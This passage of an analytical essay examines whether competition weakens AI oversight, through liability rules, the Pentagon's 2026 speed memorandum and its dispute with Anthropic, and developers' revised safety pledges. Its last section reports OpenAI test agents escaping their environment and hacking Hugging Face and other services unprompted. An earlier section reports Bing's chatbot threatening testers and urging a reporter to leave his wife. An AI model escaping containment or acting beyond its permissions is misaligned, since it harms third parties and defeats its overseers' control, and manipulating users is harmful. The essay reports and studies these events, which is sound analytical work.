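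These figures support the objection, but a count of firms understates how many businesses agents can affect. Suppose Alder, the more cautious wholesaler, has no agents but buys its accounting software from a company that uses them. An agent's mistake in that software could still stop Alder from paying its suppliers. Thousands of businesses rely on AWS in the same way, whatever their own policy on AI.

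### Insurance and liability

Firms are also cautious because they may have to pay for what their systems do. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The airline had argued it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him. The award was only about C$800, but a company that expects to lose such cases has a reason to limit what its agents can promise or pay.

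The law is less help to businesses that suffer losses through a supplier's agent. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026 and lets people claim without proving negligence. But it compensates only private individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes. A European company that lost a customer database as Lemkin did would have to rely on its contract with the supplier, and software suppliers usually limit their liability in such contracts.

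Insurers can restrain delegation by refusing to cover it. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A firm whose policy has such a clause must bear any excluded loss itself or buy separate cover. An insurer selling that cover could require backups and a second reviewer, just as insurers already make demands about passwords and logins before they cover cyberattacks.

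Replit and Amazon both added safeguards after public criticism or an internal review, apparently not because of an insurer or a court. Amazon's defence suggests how a supplier might respond to a claim. If a customer gave Kiro too much access and it deleted a live system, Amazon could again call it user error, and the customer would have to show that the agent was at fault.

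## The US military: speed as policy and the dispute with Anthropic

Replit and Amazon tightened their safeguards after something went wrong. A military has more reason to put speed first, because its rivals may become enemies in a war. Pete Hegseth, secretary of the US Department of War (the Department of Defense's name for itself since September 2025), wrote in a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (US Department of War, 2026).

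Hegseth did not define alignment, which usually means that a system pursues the goals people intend, and he did not estimate either risk.

### Targets for speed

Under the memorandum, the department's AI office ranks projects by speed and impact and reports on them every month. Seven leading projects had six months to produce a first demonstration. One develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to striking it). Another, GenAI.mil, offers commercial AI models to the department's three million staff. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) reported in May that more than 1.3 million staff had adopted AI tools.

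New models must reach users within 30 days of their public release, and the department will treat this as a main criterion when it chooses suppliers. It will also decide future funding mainly by how much people use each AI system and how the system affects missions. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. Amazon's weekly target gave its engineers a similar reason to use AI, though Hegseth's measure includes results as well as use.

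A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. When Hegseth described what to clear away, he mentioned testing and certification along with data sharing, contracting and hiring. He could have meant removing whatever slows the tests down, but his sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw the tests themselves as an obstacle. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

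In the memorandum, the person in charge gives the race as his reason for accepting more risk. Nobody at Uber or Knight Capital left a statement like this, so the link between rivalry and weak checks in those cases was a guess. The memorandum is strong evidence of motive for the third step of the argument, in which operators cut oversight because it is slow. It can't show which tests the board later waived, so it is weaker evidence of what happened next.

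Oversight was already thin before the memorandum. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises a finding by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, that the department's Responsible AI council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In February 2026 the department had filled only three of its ten responsible-AI posts. The council stopped meeting more than a year before Hegseth declared a race, so neglect explains the thin oversight at least as well as competition does.

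### Anthropic's refusal

In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of these contracts, which the outlet obtained by suing the government.

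The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed history of the military's use of Anthropic's model, Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department had used a special government version since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for that version allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets by itself. With these limits in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

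In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might use AI to combine purchased records on millions of people into a profile of each person. On weapons, he argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause.

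Hegseth's memorandum then extended the demand to every contract through which the department buys AI services, giving officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" wording. On 24 February he met Amodei and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but added that the department "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised those concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, labelling it a danger to national security, or might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

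Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. But talks continued. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal papers, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

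### Two designations, two courts

A supply-chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose products could expose its systems to spying or sabotage. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received one before. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
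|---|---|---|
| Origin of the law | A 2010 measure to protect military systems from attack | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose actions count as a risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

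In San Francisco, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a risk. The government relied entirely on a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, and the government largely abandoned the claim. Lin also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). According to MeriTalk, her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

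Four weeks later, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which can deny the military a function it wants. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes his view that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas rejected the free-speech claim, reasoning that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

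Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate subversion and deceit, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the law. She did not think Congress meant the law to apply to a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

The two courts agree more on the law than on the facts. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law, but it disagreed with her that the government had retaliated, and saw a failed negotiation instead. As a result, only one of the two designations still stands.

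On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) supports Anthropic's reading, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. On 20 November *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

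Courts can still check the department, but they are slow and more hesitant in wartime. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court was reluctant to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The case for the government

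Hegseth's main argument was that a company should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, because voters can't remove an AI company's chief executive as they can a president. Amodei accepted much of this, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Some critics of military AI accept it too. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who thinks loosened safeguards are dangerous, told The Intercept that she was worried about companies making decisions in warfare that are the state's responsibility.

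Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them for permission if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He argued that an officer facing an incoming attack would have no time to do that. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

But a company does not gain command of the army by refusing to sell its product for a particular use. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which would have left the government in full control of its operations. The democratic argument justifies choosing a different supplier, but it is harder to see how it justifies barring every military contractor from buying Claude for unrelated work.

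The government's second argument was that a supplier who can change its model is a risk. An installed copy of Claude doesn't change, but Anthropic trains each new version, and a new version might refuse tasks that the old one performed. Claude had already refused some requests in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

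Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question raised concern that the software might stop working. Amodei had already told the department that he didn't object to that use, but the majority still thought the episode gave the department reason to be uncertain.

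This is a serious concern for anyone whose life depends on the software, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, which is the obvious protection against hidden changes, but Hegseth's 30-day rule leaves them less time for testing. They could also keep using a thoroughly tested version, but the majority answered that the department can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

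### What the other developers accepted

OpenAI completed an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI says the contract rules out using its AI for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions. These limits include both of the limits Anthropic sought, at least in outline.

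The Intercept (2026) pointed out in March that OpenAI had at first published only snippets of the contract's wording. Widespread criticism then led the two sides to add to it, which restored part of a safeguard that competition had weakened. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the new text rules out deliberate use of the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It also rules out deliberately tracking Americans through personal data bought from companies, which was close to Amodei's concern. Altman said that the National Security Agency and similar agencies could not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract.

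It is hard to judge how much these limits restrain the department. The Intercept's reporters argue that the wording allows any use the government considers legal. The February contract has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The contract also provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military units.

Another document in the released files describes models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first told the outlet that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew that statement. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not a neutral party. Even on OpenAI's account, the department asked it for a model that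 would seldom refuse.

Less is public about Google and xAI. Both reached follow-up agreements for classified networks soon after Anthropic's refusal. The records released so far contain no oversight section for either company, but The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts, which may contain one. In May the department announced agreements with seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, the startup Reflection, and SpaceX, which owns xAI. DW reports that the agreed purpose was "lawful operational use". The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle to the list and presumes that the other companies accepted the same terms as OpenAI.

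### Can the buyer simply go elsewhere?

A buyer with several suppliers can evidently avoid one supplier's conditions. Hegseth told Anthropic that others would accept his terms, and three days later one did. If all four developers had insisted on the same two limits, he would have had to accept them, do without the best models, or force the companies to comply. But an agreement between the companies to refuse might have breached competition law, the obstacle Critch pointed out. Employees of two rivals, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

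This dispute fits the second step of the argument better than most of the commercial cases do. Anthropic refused the secretary's demands, lost the customer, and says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. But the pressure came from a customer using rivals as leverage, and the government then added the designation, a penalty no ordinary customer could impose. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept those demands or risk the same designation.

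Claude proved harder to stop using than to replace formally. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that, after Hegseth announced the ban, US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. The six-month transition allowed for this. In April the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, although the government still called the company a security risk. Civilian agencies stopped using Claude much faster, and the Treasury removed it from its systems within a week.

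Hegseth's memorandum requires systems built from parts that the department can swap quickly. This should make the next change of supplier easier, and it reduces the department's dependence on any one company. It does not reduce dependence on AI, and the fourth step of the argument is about what happens when an organisation can no longer do the work without AI.

It is also unclear how much protection the two limits gave in practice. They were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not see what the department asked Claude to do, so it depended on the department to report any breach. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether his company's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. The removal of the limits is therefore better evidence of what the department wanted to be free to do than of what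 it had been doing.

### Human judgment over weapons

With "any lawful use" in the contracts, the only limits on military AI are the law and the Department of Defense's own rules. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, which the department first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to make sure that the people who command or operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must also have been shown to work reliably under realistic conditions, and the people who use it must follow the law of war.

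The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. An official told Breaking Defense in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". According to a government paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, "appropriate" is a flexible term, and no fixed level of human judgment applies to every case. For instance, a commander might exercise judgment by deciding where and for how long a drone may attack a certain type of vehicle, without approving each strike.

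It also leaves out cyber operations, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. An AI model that suggests targets to a planner arguably falls outside it, although the planner's decision may depend heavily on the suggestion. In that case, human judgment is a safeguard only to the extent that the planner checks the suggestion. Anthropic's testers caught about one dangerous command in seven. They were doing a very different job, but their result is a reason not to assume that a person who approves each target has examined it.

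The rule on human judgment is department policy, so Hegseth could change it without a vote in Congress. Under the memorandum's wording, the Barrier Removal Board could also waive parts of it. On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered an update within 90 days. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", including by adapting commercial and open-source AI. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgment. In September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer.

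Some senators want to prevent the secretary from changing the rule. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would also bar the military from letting AI decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and would require the department to tell Congress about incidents with autonomous weapons. Senators of both parties have called for more safeguards. The bill does not define "appropriate", so it would not settle how much judgment a person must exercise.

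### Will the other side wait?

The case for speed depends on a claim about rivals. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future" and that the United States must update its systems faster than the enemy can adapt. He named no rival country and gave no evidence of what any rival had built. The memorandum has a classified annex and the department has secret intelligence, so evidence may exist that nobody outside the government can assess.

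China is the rival that American officials usually have in mind, and it has been open about its interest in military AI. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon. That interest doesn't mean China is close to having such weapons. In 2024 Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles on AI and warfare. The Chinese defence experts who wrote them described serious technical obstacles and doubted whether AI systems were trustworthy enough for combat. They may have exaggerated the problems to win funding, and the articles are older than today's AI models. Still, the articles suggest that Chinese experts have had much the same worries about reliability as Amodei.

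China has also accepted at least one limit on military AI. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement provides no way to verify compliance and covers only the most extreme case, where both countries have an obvious interest in avoiding an accident.

This evidence shows that China is building military AI, but not that it skips careful testing or that it would keep the same pace if the United States tested more carefully. Those are the claims that would justify accepting "imperfect alignment". Governments have misjudged their rivals' military strength before, as the United States did when it overestimated the Soviet Union's missiles.

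Hegseth also wrote that the United States already has a lead. The 2013 race model implies that a real lead would be a reason to keep the tests, although a narrow lead over a bitter rival would leave little room for caution. Hegseth did not estimate in the memorandum how large the lead is or how much of it testing would use up. Chinese planners could cite the memorandum as evidence that the United States will not wait.

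## AI developers: release races and safety pledges

The developers that sell AI to the Pentagon also compete with one another, and most have published safety policies. Anyone can compare the old and new versions to see whether the promises got weaker. The companies' conduct is harder to check, but it is better evidence about the argument's third step, cuts to oversight.

### The chatbot race of 2022–23

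OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had a similar system, LaMDA, but its executives had kept it from the public, partly because a chatbot that made things up could damage the company's reputation. Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks, according to the New York Times. In January 2023 the newspaper described a company presentation that proposed faster fairness reviews and "recalibrating" the risk Google would accept.

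Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, a day before Microsoft presented one for its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". An advertisement showed Bard making a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bing's chatbot wrote threats to some early testers and urged a reporter to leave his wife. Microsoft soon limited conversations to five exchanges.

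Bloomberg reported in April that a Google manager had overruled her team's risk assessment, which found that Bard was not ready. She replied that she had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental release.

Google's timing and internal documents suggest that it was responding to a rival, so this case is good evidence that competition leads companies to copy each other and weaken their checks. It is less certain that the releases gave companies an advantage. OpenAI gained a huge number of users, but Bing's share of the search market rose by less than one percentage point in 2023, according to StatCounter.

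### Promises about careless rivals

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, each with stricter rules on security and testing, and Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. It planned to test models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and designed the tests to give early warning. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

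At least on paper, competition raised safety standards as rivals copied Anthropic's idea of a safety framework. OpenAI followed within months and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that two of its reporting requirements paralleled Anthropic's. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU.

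All three developers also wrote about what they might do if others were less careful. Google DeepMind (2025) said it was vital that developers work together on stronger security, and its framework from the same month linked its own conduct to that of other developers.

| Date | Developer | Position on less careful rivals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Another company's dangerous model is no excuse. Only an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, could justify much looser rules |
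| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its own adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | It may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | It may lower its requirements if a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | It promises to delay its most capable models only if it is clearly ahead, or if it falls short of competitors that all have strong safeguards |

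In 2023, Anthropic refused to measure its models against other companies' dangerous ones because it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. It had reversed that position by May 2025, well before it rewrote its safety policy in 2026. In a footnote to the May 2025 version, it reasoned that if a rival had already created a serious risk, Anthropic's own contribution to it would be small. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

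Google DeepMind's later revisions went partly the other way. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that the company was expanding the risks its framework covers to include harmful manipulation. Five months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework, arguing that many such risks need society-wide solutions and that its other policies already ban political manipulation. In April 2026 Google DeepMind raised its security standard to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that version, calls it an improvement but says that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

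### Why Anthropic gave up its pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause. Its dispute with the Pentagon reached a crisis that week, but people inside the company had been arguing for the change for about a year.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but these results did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

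Competitive pressure appears most clearly in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer).

These statements are strong evidence of motive. But the July 2026 version of the same policy says that the situation Anthropic feared "has not yet arisen". Anthropic weakened its promise because of what it expected rivals to do, before it had faced a long pause that they could exploit.

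To comply with its old promise, Anthropic built filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it put the stricter set of safeguards into force in May 2025. It later described the cost as reasonable. Also in May 2025, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It said the dangers at that level did not depend much on such people stealing a model.

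Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If it is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is close to the 2013 race model's prediction that a leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. In a close race against a careless rival, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" stopping but does not promise to.

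Anthropic also committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, having outside experts review it in some circumstances, and grading its own progress towards public safety goals. These reports should help outsiders judge the danger and criticise the company if it goes ahead anyway, but they do not oblige it to stop.

### OpenAI's rival clause and the Astra delay

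OpenAI's clause allows it to weaken a safeguard only after rigorously confirming that a rival has released or developed a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks.

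These conditions still leave OpenAI a lot of room to weaken its safeguards. Suppose they stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model that stops 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be the more protective of the two. It could also argue that the overall risk had barely changed, because anyone refused by its model could use the rival's. A third developer could then make the same argument about its own model. Each addition to the risk might look small even as the number of dangerous models grew.

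In the summer of 2026, however, OpenAI tightened its safeguards after a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and signs that its next model, Astra, might be exceptionally good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI also required stronger barriers between its research systems and the internet, and extended its automated monitoring.

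The monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This is a rare estimate of the burden a precaution places on a developer, though it covers only one precaution. A rival without such monitoring could use that computing power to improve its models.

The events also tested a stricter rule in the 2025 framework: if a model reached the "Critical" level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published when the framework came out, noted that OpenAI had not yet said what those safeguards would be. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might be at that level. Some of Astra's training and testing met the new security rules and went ahead, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused.

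OpenAI then rated Astra "Critical", its first model to get that rating, and released it on 3 September, 27 days after its first determination. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first, and that only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI accepted some delay, and its August account did not cite a rival's conduct to justify weakening anything. But the company both wrote the standard for resuming work and decided when it had met that standard. In 2025 it had said that it expected to update the framework before any model became "Critical". Eleven days after its determination about Astra, it was still promising that revision, which Constantin describes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

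### Less time for testing

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week. OpenAI launched the model one day before Google's annual developer conference. The company said it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers were getting only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, while some had been given six months with GPT-4. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The paper's sources blamed competitive pressure. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's new framework appeared shortly after these reports.

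OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its checks more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In the framework, it also said that it could now improve models more often and with less training, so it needed tests that could keep up. A week of automated checks may cover more than a month of manual ones, but automated tests look for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and testers may need more than a month to find new ones.

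In the first year under its safety policy, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests left out basic methods for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic disclosed these lapses in October 2024 and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The change could mean better testing, a looser rule, or both.

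It is easier to verify that a safety report was late than that testing was short. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety document about three weeks later, saying that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report because it did not consider it a frontier model, but it published *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra on the day of release. A safety report published weeks after the model cannot help customers decide whether to start using the model, or give outsiders a chance to object before its release.

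The highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or worse. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and its grades combine many measures. They are useful for comparing companies, but they cannot show whether competition lowered any company's standards.

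### Investors and Anthropic's share offering

Training frontier models takes a lot of money, and investors could press developers to release products sooner. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had raised $30 billion, and it published its new policy twelve days later. No public evidence links the two events. A later funding round valued the company at $965 billion, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. In November, Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion. The Associated Press called it the biggest such offering ever.

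Before the sale, Morningstar advised investors to check Anthropic's prospectus for safety incidents and to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit income from the best models. Its figures imply that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in July, or $1.2 billion a week. Delaying a new model would not stop that income, because customers could keep paying for the existing ones, but it could send some of them to a rival with a better model.

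SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* argues that a listing would probably force the company to choose between its shareholders and its mission. Anthropic has some legal protection as a public benefit corporation, a status it could keep after listing. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that this form requires the company to balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so the protection depends on the directors choosing to use it.

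Investors have not yet punished Anthropic for caution in any obvious way. Eleven days after the listing, it announced a delay to its next training run. Fortune reported that by 4 December its shares were about 45% above the offer price. But share prices depend on many other things, and investors had only had a few days to react to a short delay.

### Moonshot's weaker hacker

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot deliberately reduced the hacking ability of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

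Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%, so the company gave up only about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model was still far better at hacking. On 4 November Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Anyone with enough computing power can now run Kimi without Moonshot's filters. Leaving dangerous material out of training is one of the few safeguards that can still work after the weights are public, although a skilled group could train the missing abilities back in.

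Despite the precaution, Moonshot's Kimi ranked first among models with public weights on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis on 3 December, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Most customers don't buy a model to attack computer networks, so Moonshot probably lost few sales by removing this ability. This resembles the version of the race model in which safety barely lowers a team's score.

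### Is a conditional pledge a retreat?

A developer that promises to stop regardless of what others do may lose its lead to a less careful competitor. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor. OpenAI later paused some of its training without any law requiring it, which partly contradicts their claim. But that pause lasted only two weeks, and the case for making a pause depend on what competitors do is much stronger when it might last a year.

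A conditional promise can also give rivals a reason to adopt safeguards, because they know that Anthropic will match them. If they knew that Anthropic would stop in any case, they could gain by racing ahead. The conditional promise creates the situation in the earlier example with a 40% risk of catastrophe, where trust was enough to stop the race.

Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong case for its safety. If there were five such competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of qualifying, all five would qualify only about a third of the time. A single careless developer would release Anthropic from the promise. Anthropic also judges the evidence itself, and if it is unsure, the promise does not apply.

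The 2026 policy is therefore a retreat from the promise of 2023. Anthropic gave up its earlier rule before the danger it cited had appeared, although the rule had made it build real safeguards and the burden was manageable. The new rule would be more convincing if someone other than the competitors judged who was being careful, and Anthropic itself recommends that outside bodies judge developers' safety cases. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published an explanation of how it complies. But the law leaves most of the framework's content to the developer, so a company can weaken its promises and still comply.

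## The 2026 attempt to slow down

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back part of its training, although no rival had promised to do the same. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI developer can slow down alone. If they are right, a company that holds back should soon lose ground or change its mind.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to attack anyone. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) reports that the agents had first opened unauthorised channels in May, but that OpenAI noticed only in mid-July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had also hacked four other, unnamed services.

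OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided job by job what could restart. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed, and OpenAI said that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* points out that the pause was partial, because smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI also expects staff to stop a job if they receive the most serious kind of alert and can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

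It is unclear whether competition had weakened OpenAI's oversight. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. The New York Times later reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began, as Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. That is evidence of weak oversight, but it doesn't show that the executives were worried about a rival. Torreggiani and colleagues add that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked other organisations during security tests.

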